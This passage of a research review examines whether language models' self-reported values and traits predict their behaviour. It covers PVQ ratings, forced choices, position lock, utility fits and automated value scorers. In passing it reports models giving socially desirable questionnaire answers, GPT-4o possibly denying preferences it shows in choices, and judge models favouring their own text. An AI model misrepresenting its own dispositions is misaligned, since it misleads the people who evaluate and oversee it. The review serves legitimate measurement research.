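The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Noise in the human ratings lowers this correlation but cannot explain why it is so low, because the ratings' reliability of .31 to .62 would still allow correlations as high as .55 to .78. People and judges also agreed fairly well about how the models behaved.

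Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings of the five traits, yet those ratings had a slightly negative correlation with the models' self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations below average, while people rated it slightly above average.

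Verbosity was a partial exception. Models' self-reported verbosity correlated at .40 with human ratings of their verbosity. Those ratings had a reliability of only .31, so the highest correlation to expect is about .56, and .40 is 71% of that. But the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also correlated at only .12 with the number of words a model wrote. If the self-reports predict anything about verbosity, it is probably how much unrequested material people notice, not the length of the reply.

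### When model judges agree with self-reports

On responsiveness, self-reports matched the model judges (.53) much better than people (.18), even though people and judges agreed with each other (.59). A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have concluded that it worked.

The responsiveness items describe a good assistant as one that adapts to the user, organises its answers and engages with the problem. The judges may have learned a similar idea of a good assistant from their own training and applied it when they rated the samples. Self-reports and judge ratings would then share something that human ratings lack. Contreras tested whether this was length, formatting or enthusiasm by adjusting for word count, markdown and exclamation marks, and the correlation between self-reports and judge ratings was still .67. Those features therefore do not explain the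 agreement, though other features of style might.

If one common trait lay behind all three measurements, and each measurement increased with it, the correlation between self-report and human ratings should be at least

.53 × .59 = .31

The observed .18 is lower, but the confidence interval for the shortfall includes zero, so a single common trait remains possible. The difference between .53 and .18 has a p-value of .042, which Contreras did not correct for the other traits. A Bonferroni correction for five traits would raise it to .21. The comparison also favours the model judges because they rated every sample, while people rated only 300. Correcting the human correlation for unreliability raises it from .18 to .26. The result does not establish a shared bias, but it is a good reason to check model judges against people, especially given other evidence that judges favour long answers and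 text from their own model.

None of Contreras's five traits is a value. A self-report about disclaimers describes the model's own output, whereas a PVQ rating expresses a priority, so the rating could be informative even if the self-report is wrong. The study does show that a questionnaire with excellent reliability can fail to predict behaviour even when its items describe things that models do. Some of its self-report items were statements to rate, and others were short scenarios with four options. For the same intended behaviour, the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. Noise may be part of the reason, since each behaviour had only five scenario items. Still, if training gives a model a description of itself, that description apparently does not guide its answers in every self-report format.

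### From general ratings to particular decisions

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared PVQ ratings with choices between values in specific situations in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They built VALACT-15K, a set of 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. For each question, GPT-4o or Qwen-2.5 wrote four possible actions, each meant to express a different value. In a sample of 50 questions, experts correctly identified the action for a given value 91.3% of the time, so the labels are mostly sound.

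Ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3, answered these questions and the 40-item PVQ. Huang and colleagues also recruited 55 people and kept the 47 who passed the attention checks. The correlation between ratings and choices was .32 for the models and .41 for the people.

Few psychologists would conclude from the human figure of .41 that people have no values, so the models' figure of .32 alone is poor evidence that models have none. Both figures are imprecise because each rests on average profiles of only ten values. The models also do not provide ten independent tests, because their choice profiles were almost identical, with correlations of .99 to 1.00 for every pair.

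This similarity also prevents VALACT-15K from testing value identity. Subtracting the average profile from each model's choices leaves almost nothing that could match its distinctive ratings. The near-perfect agreement may come from the questions. In one, a separated parent is upset that the other parent plans to take their three-year-old to a new partner's house without discussing it first. One option is to insist on being consulted about all future plans, and another is to propose a meeting to clarify their agreement. Most advisers would suggest the meeting, whatever their values. If many questions are like this, the profile mainly shows which values tend to produce sensible advice. Consistent with this explanation, the average choices of people and models correlated at .99, even though individual people's profiles differed widely.

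*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) also studies stated values and actions. Song and colleagues list it among the studies without validated realistic items. In such a study, a mismatch may mean that the model acted against its stated value, or only that the action was not a valid measure of that value.

Another possible source of disagreement is how researchers extract an answer from the model. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three common methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The simplest method is token likelihood, which takes the probability that the model's next token is the letter of each option. A second method considers the complete answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", and calculates its perplexity, which is lower for more probable text:

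perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

Each option's share is then 1 divided by its perplexity, scaled so that the shares add up to 1. The third method has the model write an answer ten times and counts how often it picks each option.

The researchers tested open-weight models from the Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All three methods gave different results when the researchers changed the style of the prompt, reversed the options or replaced their labels. Perplexity was the most stable method overall, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. However, Shen and colleagues point out that a method could be perfectly stable and still useless if it always gave every option the same probability.

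They therefore tested whether the extracted answers predicted how much a model favoured particular actions. For example, one survey question is about how important family is in the respondent's life. In a matching scenario, a spouse suggests that the elderly parents move in, and the model separately rates the actions of preparing a room for them and finding an assisted living facility nearby. The correlation between survey answers and action ratings was mostly .1 to .3 for all three methods, but reached about .4 for written answers from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models.

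Here the content changed from a general question to a specific case, but the model still rated the actions one at a time, so a change from ratings to choices cannot explain the weak correlation. A model with a single set of values can still show some disagreement of this kind, as in the example of the ugly scarf, but its general answers are then of limited use for predicting its decisions.

### Does social desirability explain the consistency?

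People often give answers that make them look good, and training rewards models for helpful and considerate replies. A model that rates every item by how admirable it sounds might give three benevolence items 6, 6 and 5, and three power items 2, 1 and 2. Which value an item measures would then account for about 95% of the variation in the ratings. Someone who sincerely cared more about benevolence than power could give exactly the same answers. Subtracting the average rating would not distinguish the two cases, because it removes only a habit of agreeing with everything.

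Several findings suggest that models give socially desirable answers. Salecha and colleagues, as summarised by Contreras, found that models shifted their personality ratings towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items, and that more capable models shifted further. In Song and colleagues' tests, models rated benevolence and universalism well above power, but power was higher in every model's probability profile than in its ratings.

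Song and colleagues also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised the ratings for prosocial values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding probabilities rose in only seven. It also made PVQ ratings more consistent, raising average eta-squared from .417 to .613, but did not do the same for the disguised items (.453 before and .447 after). That difference appeared in all four pairs, but with only four pairs, the lowest p-value a one-sided sign test can give is .0625, which is the value Song and colleagues report. Tuning seems to strengthen a model's response to values that are easy to recognise. It also changed the probabilities in a similar way across the four pairs, but those changes did not match the changes in the ratings.

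Desirability does not easily explain why models differ, because their profiles would be the same if every model gave the most admirable answer. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and in English. The models shared a pattern of high prosocial scores and low dominance scores, but repeated runs of one model were much more alike than runs of different models, and the researchers could identify a model from its answers. Items without a usable answer also helped distinguish the models. They made up about 2% of items for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The questionnaires did not include the PVQ.

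Models could still differ in how strongly they lean towards desirable answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, analysed the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotion regulation and other subjects. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, and the single dimension that captured the most variation across the 45 scores accounted for 47.1% of it. This figure describes only the summary scores, which leave out whatever else each questionnaire measures.

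To find out what the dimension means, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology interns rate 300 items without seeing the models' answers, and could relate 289 of them to the dimension. Models at one end agreed more with items about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences, while models at the other end agreed more with socially desirable items. Both associations remained after controlling for the other properties the interns rated, and the one with desirability was stronger (a standardised coefficient of −.41, against .23 for inner experience). A model can therefore differ from others on many questionnaires at once because it agrees more with items about inner experience or less with socially desirable ones, even if its priorities are the same.

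Together, the rated properties explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension, so desirability and claims of experience are only part of what separates the models' answers. For the PVQ, desirability can explain why benevolence ranks above power, and recognition of the subject can explain why items about one value get similar ratings. Desirability would not explain a stable order between two equally admirable values, especially if that order differed from model to model.

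## Choices, option order and the freedom not to choose

A model that rates both benevolence and universalism 6 out of 6 has not ranked one above the other. If it has to choose between an action that serves benevolence and one that serves universalism, it must favor one of them. Forced choices are therefore useful for values that all sound admirable, where ratings bunch together at the top of the scale. They also prevent a model from agreeing with everything, because picking one option means rejecting the other.

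A forced choice produces a single letter, which doesn't show how strong the model's preference is or whether it has one. A model that strongly prefers option A, one that slightly prefers it and one that has no preference but must choose can all answer "A". At temperature zero, all three will probably repeat that answer every time. Sampling many answers at a higher temperature gives some idea of the preference's strength, since a model that picks A in 99% of runs seems to have a clearer preference than one that picks it in 60%. Indifference is harder to detect, because a model that can't answer "neither" still has to pick a letter.

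### Position lock

To correct for option order, researchers usually show each pair twice with the positions swapped and average the results. This works for a mild bias. If a model picks security over self-direction in 80% of runs when security is option A and in 60% when it is option B, the average of 70% is a reasonable estimate of its preference. But a model that always answers "A" will pick security in 100% of runs in one order and 0% in the other, which gives the same 50% average as a model that picks each value half the time in both orders.

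In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) use the term "position lock" for a model choosing the same position even when the options swap places. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time in both orders, so it picked each option half the time and looked perfectly balanced on average. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, and it picked the same option in 93% of its runs.

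Their summary measure shows how one-sided a model's choices are:

extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

where P is the share of runs, over both orders, in which the model picks a given option. Extremity is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it splits evenly on every dilemma. Six of the models scored between .77 and .95. Opus 4.8 scored .34, Claude Sonnet 5 scored .48 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored .06, which would normally suggest that these three have weak preferences. However, their most common letter was the same in both orders on 11, 9 and 18 of the 18 dilemmas, respectively. On the seven dilemmas where Opus 4.8 was not locked, its extremity was .62.

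Some of these matches could be luck. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would have a majority for A in 20 runs with probability .412, a majority for B with the same probability, and otherwise a tie. The probability of the same majority letter in both orders would be

2 × .412² = .339

or about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. Opus 4.8's count of 11 is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ .017), and DeepSeek's 18 is far less likely still, but Sonnet 5's count of 9 could be (p ≈ .12). Won and colleagues also found a correlation of −.986 between position lock and extremity. As they point out, this is mostly built into the measures, because a locked dilemma has a P near .5 and so pulls extremity down.

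They then measured the three models again, accessing them in different ways. They usually accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's subscription command-line tool, and DeepSeek through an agent program that left little room for reasoning.

| Model | Measure | Usual client | Direct API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Extremity | .34 | .66 | .64 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 61% | 39% | 22% |
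| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extremity | .48 | .79 | .67 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Extremity | .06 | No answers | .63 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 100% | No answers | 22% |

Reasoning was off in the first two conditions, so the rise in extremity for the Claude models came from changing the client. Enabling reasoning reduced position lock further but did not make the choices more one-sided. The instructions that the client adds to the prompt are a plausible cause of the rise. When Won and colleagues added generic agent instructions to the direct API, the choices of both Claude models shifted, but not towards the profile that the client had produced.

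The client also affected whether Opus 4.8 would choose at all. It never refused through the client, but it refused 10.3% of the time through the direct API, for example on the grounds that a one-letter answer would distort a judgement that depends on the situation. Refusals can also cause scoring errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 runs of one dilemma, but an early version of the scoring software read a letter from the text of those refusals as the model's choice, which wrongly made the model look locked.

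### Reporting the two orders separately

We can tell these cases apart by comparing the results from the two orders, but not from their average. The table shows invented results for a choice between security and self-direction, with 20 runs in each order.

| Pattern | Security chosen when it is A | Security chosen when it is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable choice | 19 | 18 | .93 |
| Position lock | 20 | 0 | .50 |
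| Divided answers | 11 | 9 | .50 |
| Preference plus position bias | 20 | 11 | .78 |

Many studies collect only one answer in each order. A reversal then means that the model gave the same letter both times and so picked a different option after the swap. A reversal on one pair does not establish position lock, because a model that chooses between the letters at random, with equal probability, will reverse on about half of all pairs. Across many pairs, random choice produces about as many reversals towards A as towards B, while position lock produces reversals towards one letter.

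A study should therefore report four shares for each model: stable choices, reversals towards A, reversals towards B, and pairs without a usable answer. Suppose a model makes stable choices on 60% of pairs and reverses on 36%. If nearly all the reversals are towards A, the model probably picks A regardless of content on about a third of the pairs. If they are split evenly, it may be guessing. Random guesses are stable as often as they reverse, so about 36 of the 60 percentage points of stable choices could also be guesses.

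Won and colleagues recommend that studies with repeated runs report the share of locked dilemmas alongside extremity and compare that share with the level expected by chance. If many dilemmas are locked, the study should also report extremity for the rest. This second figure can't replace the overall result because it covers only the dilemmas where the model responded to the content.

### Position lock as indifference

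In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue instead that position lock, always picking the same letter, is how some models express indifference when they have to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. With the sum raised to $10,000 it picked the money in both orders, and with the sum lowered to $1,000 it picked the car in both orders. The letter decided the answer only when the options were close in value. Across many models, counting locked pairs as 50–50 also improved predictions of choices the researchers had held back.

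Financial choices provide similar evidence. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between portfolios described by their expected return and risk. When both options were the same portfolio, most of the models put nearly all their probability on one letter, with GPT-4o splitting roughly 99.5% to 0.5%. Yet whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, every model ranked it above the other.

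The second result is weaker than it looks because Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position before they scored it. They worked with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose A's logit is 3 points higher than B's when A is the better portfolio, and 1 point higher when B is. Half the difference between these two leads is 1 point in favour of the better portfolio, so the model passes the test even though A was the more probable answer both times. According to Buchanan and Foster, position matters only when the portfolios are identical or nearly so, but the corrected scores alone would not reveal an exception.

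Indifference explains GPT-4o's choices about the car well, but it explains DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices in the dilemmas poorly, because that model would have to be indifferent on all 18 and then have clear preferences on most of them once it had room to reason. The test with the car would also work for value dilemmas. If a slightly better version of one option breaks the lock, the model was probably close to indifferent. If even a large improvement makes no difference, the model is not responding to the content.

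### The case for coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues claim more generally that language models have coherent preferences, and that these become more coherent as models grow more capable. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually sampled each prompt ten times and combined the answers from both orders of the options.

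They summarised the choices with a Thurstonian model, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but gives every option its own amount of noise as well as a strength. Each option x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 1, x should win about 76% of the time. Like Bradley-Terry strengths, the fitted utilities predict new choices well only if the choices roughly fit a single scale.

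One way to check is to look for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. For the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three options. The fitted utilities were also more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities hardly changed with the language, the phrasing of the question or the labels of the options.

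This is strong evidence that the more capable of these models choose consistently in this format. But the link with capability could come from the format. MMLU also uses lettered options, so a model that has trouble connecting letters with content will do badly on MMLU and give inconsistent preferences. Common knowledge could also explain much of the preference order, because nearly any model trained on human text will rank saving a child from a terminal illness above receiving a parrot.

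The utilities of different models became more similar as capability rose. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this convergence comes from overlapping training data. A coherent preference order that most capable models share is not evidence of value identity.

Buchanan and Foster found more room for differences between models, in a much narrower domain. For their seven open-weight models they could read the strength of a preference directly from the logits:

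log-odds of A over B = (logit of A − logit of B) / temperature

For the five closed models they mostly estimated the odds from repeated answers. They then described each model's attitude to risk with a single number β:

value of a portfolio = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. For the open-weight models, this formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the log-odds after correction for position. All 12 models were averse to risk, with estimates of β from .003 for Qwen 3 8B to .011 for Ministral 3 8B. That difference would change decisions. With these estimates, Qwen should prefer a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30% to one with 5% and 10%, and Ministral should prefer the safer one.

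The models also ranked the portfolios mostly consistently. When a model's first two choices in a triad implied a third, the third agreed at least 95.7% of the time for 11 of the models, and 85.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. The strength of the preferences was much less stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both of the others, which should not affect the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. They scored the result with an index that is 1 if the odds stay the same and .5 if they change by a factor of three. The index ranged from .92 for Llama 3.1 8B to .12 for Gemma 4 31B, and five models scored below .5. So even an exact measurement of a preference's strength may apply only to the set of options used.

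### Ten lives for one

The most disturbing result in *Utility Engineering* depends on strengths as well as order. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between outcomes that involved different numbers of lives in different countries. From its choices they inferred that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They fitted a curve for each country:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

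If two countries have the same a, the numbers of lives with equal utility stand in the ratio

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

A ratio of ten to one therefore requires b₂ − b₁ to be about 2.3 times a. This gap is large if the number of lives strongly affects the model's choices and small if it hardly affects them, so the ratio alone does not show how large the gap is. For example, if a is .1 and every outcome has a variance of 1, a gap of .23 gives a ratio of ten to one, but with equal numbers of lives the model would pick the favoured country only about 56% of the time.

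Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created the preference, so they had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on two scales. The model again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale, which had no middle option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one. They conclude that the way researchers ask largely creates such answers, which should not count as evidence of deep biases.

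The experiment shows that the preference depends on the format, but not why. GPT-4o may be indifferent, or it may have learned in training to call all lives equal whenever it can. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. Indifference alone doesn't explain the unequal scores on the four-point scale, because a purely indifferent model should score both sides equally once both orders are averaged. A slight preference would explain them, because the scale has no midpoint and the model must pick a side. Khan and colleagues tested only one model here and averaged its ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not directly test the figure of ten to one.

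A better test would offer the neutral option in choices between unequal numbers of lives, such as ten in the United States and one in Japan. Choosing the ten would count against the exchange rate inferred for GPT-4o. If the model still answered "no preference", its neutral answers could hardly mean that it values every life equally.

### Sixteen values and 3,000 dilemmas

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied how neutral answers affect a comparison between models' general priorities and their specific decisions. It tested 24 models with LitmusValues, a method from Chiu and colleagues (2025), who drew its 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. The values include truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity.

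In the abstract part, Mahajan and colleagues asked a model which of two values should have priority. They tested every pair in both orders with five phrasings, and ranked the values by the share of comparisons each won, counting only those with a definite answer.

The specific decisions come from the AIRiskDilemmas dataset. Chiu and colleagues started with 1,040 short questions, such as whether the model would lie to save a sick child, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each into ten detailed dilemmas with two possible actions. A language model labelled the values behind each action, and people checked the labels. The evaluation uses 3,000 of these dilemmas. When a model picks an action, the choice counts as a win for every value behind that action and a loss for every value behind the other. Elo scores are calculated from these wins and losses. This method makes it hard to separate values that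 often appear together. If a model lets a lie stand to save a life, for example, protection and care can both get a win even if only one of them affected the choice.

Mahajan and colleagues compared the two rankings under three conditions. In some of them, models could also answer that both options were equal or that it depended.

| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between the two rankings | Its association with capability (16 models) |
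|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely; about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −.20 (p = .47) |
| In the abstract questions | Higher across models; about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B | .58 (p = .02) |
| In the abstract questions and the dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models | −.04 (p = .88) |

With 16 values, about one in twenty pairs of random rankings has a correlation beyond ±.50, so the first figure for Llama is compatible with no agreement at all, but the second is not. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of weak preferences. When a model can answer that two values are equal, it doesn't have to pick one arbitrarily, and the remaining comparisons reflect priorities it expresses without being forced to choose.

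But the rankings leave out neutral answers, which changes what the correlation measures. Between 48% and 100% of the answers to the abstract questions were neutral, so the rankings exclude almost half of the comparisons even for the most decisive model. Suppose a model gives a definite answer in only two comparisons involving privacy, and privacy wins both. Its win rate is 100%, so it ranks above truthfulness if truthfulness wins 60 of 70 definite comparisons, or 86%. Models also give neutral answers to different questions, so the rankings of two models are no longer based on the same comparisons.

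The correlations of .2 and .7 measure different things, so the second does not correct the first. The lower figure compares all the model's forced abstract choices with its forced decisions in dilemmas. The higher one compares those decisions with only the abstract preferences the model stated when it could also answer neutrally. To test whether weak preferences explain the difference, researchers could take the forced abstract answers and keep only the pairs on which the same model later gave a definite answer. If the correlation rises to about .7, weak preferences explain the low figure. If it stays low, adding the neutral option also changed the answers on the remaining pairs.

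Excluding neutral answers to the dilemmas can also leave very few choices from which to rank a model's values. Some models from the Mistral family gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, and Gemma 3 4B answered that the actions were equal about 70% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues dropped models only if more than 99% of their answers were neutral, so a model with 98% would stay in the analysis with 60 definite choices to rank 16 values. A near-zero correlation between that ranking and the model's stated priorities would not be evidence that its choices contradict them. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining choices are an unreliable summary of the model's behaviour, and they recommend modelling neutral answers instead of discarding them.

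The association with capability is also tentative. It appears in only one of the three conditions and covers only the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A Bonferroni correction for three tests would raise the p-value from .02 to .06. The ordinary correlation for the same data is .42 (p = .11). Models from the same family are not independent cases. The association may also arise because more capable models use the answer "it depends" more selectively.

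Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and told it always to follow the higher-ranked value. Agreement rose slightly for a few small models but fell for many others and for all the Claude models, whereas obeying the instruction should have raised it. A long list of priorities in the prompt was evidently not enough to control the decisions, although such a list is also hard to apply when an action has several values behind it.

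Even a correlation of .7 would not establish that the two measurements capture the same values. The model makes choices in both, so the response format barely changes, and nobody has subtracted the average profile of the 24 models from these results.

### Consistent within an interface, different between interfaces

Coherent choices also don't show by themselves how a model will rate responses or answer freely. For example, with three responses to the divorce case that stand for security, self-direction and benevolence, a model might choose security over self-direction, self-direction over benevolence, and security over benevolence, in both presentation orders. It could still rank them in the opposite order when it rates them one at a time, giving benevolence 6, self-direction 5 and security 4.

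The choices contain no cycle and the ratings also form an order, so a utility scale fits each perfectly. Yet the rank correlation between the two orders is −1. Three options can be ranked in six ways, all of them transitive, so a check for cycles does not show whether two interfaces produce the same order. The student who always chose Bet B but always put a higher price on Bet A was likewise consistent within each task, even though the two tasks ranked the bets in opposite orders.

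Testing whether a model's values agree across formats requires asking about the same things in two ways. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, and compared the written answers with utilities inferred from forced choices. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is real agreement between two formats, but the open question still asks the model to pick one thing. And since capable models have similar utilities, another model's utilities might have predicted the answers almost as well.

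Khan and colleagues compared separate ratings with direct comparisons, using job cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. There were 100 pairs of letters for each of six dimensions. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, either rated the two letters separately or marked on a five-point scale which one they preferred. The average preference differed significantly between the two formats on three of the six dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating also changed the results on three dimensions, and by larger amounts. These changes in averages don't show how often a model preferred one letter in its ratings and the other in the comparison.

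Freedman and Toni studied individual decisions. They had models choose between drugs, policies or software products, and separately asked them, in a new conversation, how decisive each attribute was on a scale from 0 to 1. They added up the scores for the attributes that favoured each option and treated the option with the higher total as the implied choice. This implied choice matched the one predicted from the model's past decisions 76.7% of the time. Some of this agreement arises because the levels in the prompt already show which option is better on each attribute. Still, the stated weights can't be far from those inferred from past decisions if they so often lead to the same option.

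The two sets of weights agreed less about which attribute mattered most. Their match rate was 61.3%, almost the same as the rate for the attribute that models named when they chose. But many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed about equally to the option the model picked. Freedman and Toni sorted the decisions by the gap between those two contributions. The named attribute differed from the inferred one 42.0% of the time in the quarter of decisions with the smallest gaps, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest.

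The same could be true of values. If security and benevolence are nearly tied for a model, a small change in the question can swap them, and a rank correlation treats that swap like one between two values that are far apart in strength. A disagreement between interfaces is better evidence against a shared profile when it involves values that each interface separates clearly.

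## Generated text and the scorers that assign values to it

If a model's free-text answers seem to express different values from its ratings, its priorities may differ between the two formats, or the scorer may have assigned the wrong values to the text.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks a language model what a team leader should do when her colleagues object to an early product launch. The model writes that she shouldn't use her rank to force the launch through, and should keep the safety tests and ask the team what worries them.

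A scorer can first split the answer into statements and discard any that express no value, such as a remark about the launch date. It then matches each remaining statement with a value and judges whether the text supports or opposes that value. The scores below are invented.

| Statement | Value | Probability of support | Probability of opposition | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use rank to force the launch | Power | .05 | .90 | −.85 |
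| Keep the safety tests | Security | .95 | .00 | +.95 |
| Ask the team what worries them | Benevolence | .70 | .05 | +.65 |

The signed score is the probability that the answer supports a value minus the probability that it opposes that value. The answer criticises power, so power scores below the seven values that the answer doesn't address, which score 0. A scorer that records only whether a value is present would in effect add the two probabilities, and power would tie with security at .95. Both scorers describe the text correctly, but only the signed score shows which values the answer favours.

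The last step is to average the scores over many answers, which combines two quantities:

average signed score ≈ share of answers in which the scorer finds the value × average direction where it finds it

Chetvergov and colleagues' main scorer found self-direction in 28% of the free answers they collected for STONIC, more often than any other value. Its average direction was only +.30, so it came fifth in the signed profile. Universalism appeared in 4.5% of answers, which nearly always supported it (+.96), but it came ninth because it was rare. Power appeared in 6.8%, with an average direction of −.03, because support and opposition almost cancelled out.

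### Three kinds of scorer

STONIC's main scorer, which pairs a statement extractor with ValueLlama, follows these steps closely. It comes from a method called Generative Psychometrics (GPV). According to Chetvergov and colleagues, GPV's developers reported that ValueLlama was right about relevance 90.0% of the time and about direction 91.5% of the time on 200 test items. Trained annotators also accepted more than 85% of the extracted statements. If errors at the three steps were independent, a statement would get through all of them correctly with a probability of about

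.85 × .90 × .915 = .70

The second kind of scorer is a classifier built on DeBERTa, a language model often used to label text. It gives the probability that a text expresses each of 19 narrower Schwartz values, but doesn't distinguish support for a value from opposition to it. Three crowdworkers labelled each argument in its training data. A researcher can run it on the statements GPV extracts, on each sentence, or on the whole answer.

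FULCRA takes the whole answer and predicts ten signed scores at once. GPT and human annotators produced its training labels together, and three annotators trained in psychology corrected the uncertain cases. All three kinds of scorer therefore have some human validation, but on other texts and under different labelling rules.

### Five scorers on the same answers

Chetvergov and colleagues combined these methods into five scorers and ran all of them on the same free answers. The last two columns compare each scorer's results on individual answers with those from DeBERTa run sentence by sentence.

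| Scorer | Judges direction | Answers with any nonzero score | Answers with a score of .5 or more | Rank correlation | Same top value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPV + ValueLlama | Yes | 53.1% | 50.9% | .311 | 31.3% |
| GPV + DeBERTa | No | 96.3% | 23.2% | .842 | 58.8% |
| DeBERTa, by sentence | No | 97.1% | 29.9% | (reference) | (reference) |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | No | 97.1% | 62.9% | .976 | 82.2% |
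| FULCRA | Yes | 97.1% | 97.0% | .456 | 32.1% |

The gap between 53.1% for ValueLlama and 97.1% for DeBERTa is weak evidence that ValueLlama misses the values in nearly half of all answers. DeBERTa's figure counts any score above zero, and a classifier rarely returns a probability of exactly zero. If only scores of .5 or more count, ValueLlama finds a value in more answers than DeBERTa does when it scores them sentence by sentence. ValueLlama does miss some values: Chetvergov and colleagues examined eight answers to which it assigned no value and DeBERTa assigned a strong one, and all eight contained an explicit statement about a value. But they picked these eight because the scorers disagreed, so these answers can't be used to estimate how often ValueLlama misses a value.

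Most of the disagreement between the scorers arises when they assign values to the text, not when they divide it up. Running DeBERTa on whole answers instead of sentences barely changes the order of the values (correlation .976), and extracting statements with GPV first changes it somewhat more (.842). Replacing DeBERTa with ValueLlama on the same extracted statements changes it far more (.290). Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because only ValueLlama can record that an answer opposes power.

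The remaining disagreements between scoring methods are harder to justify. DeBERTa often labelled statements about environmental responsibility as universalism, while ValueLlama assigned them no value. A mention of illegality and fear of arrest could count as conformity when the classifier read the text directly and as security after GPV had extracted the statement.

These differences remain after averaging. Universalism is the top value in the extracted statements when DeBERTa classifies them, but second to last when ValueLlama does. ValueLlama and FULCRA agree better on the overall order of values, with a median correlation of .71 between their profiles of the same model. However, their top value is the same for only three of the 34 models (8.8%).

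The scorers agree even less on the prewritten responses behind STONIC's rating and choice profiles, with correlations of .11 to .14 among the three scorers compared.

### What people found in the answers

Chetvergov and colleagues had three annotators label 200 free answers from nine instruction-tuned models to see which scorer comes closest to human judgement. For each of the ten values, an annotator marked whether the answer supported it, opposed it, mentioned it without a clear direction, or did not contain it.

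Two annotators agreed on whether a value was present 73.8% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which Fleiss's kappa corrects for:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was .415, which implies chance agreement of about 55%. When the labels included direction, it was .403. Chetvergov and colleagues call this moderate agreement. Even careful readers often disagree about whether a short piece of advice expresses a value such as conformity, so no scorer can match all of them.

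They then used the majority label as the reference and tested how well three of the five scorers detected whether a value was present, ignoring its direction. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a scorer gives a higher score to a value that is present than to one that is absent, so random guessing gives .5.

| Scorer | Answers | AUROC | Average precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULCRA | 91 | .893 | .809 | .806 |
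| GPV + DeBERTa | 200 | .784 | .640 | .629 |
| GPV + ValueLlama | 200 | .585 | .410 | .329 |

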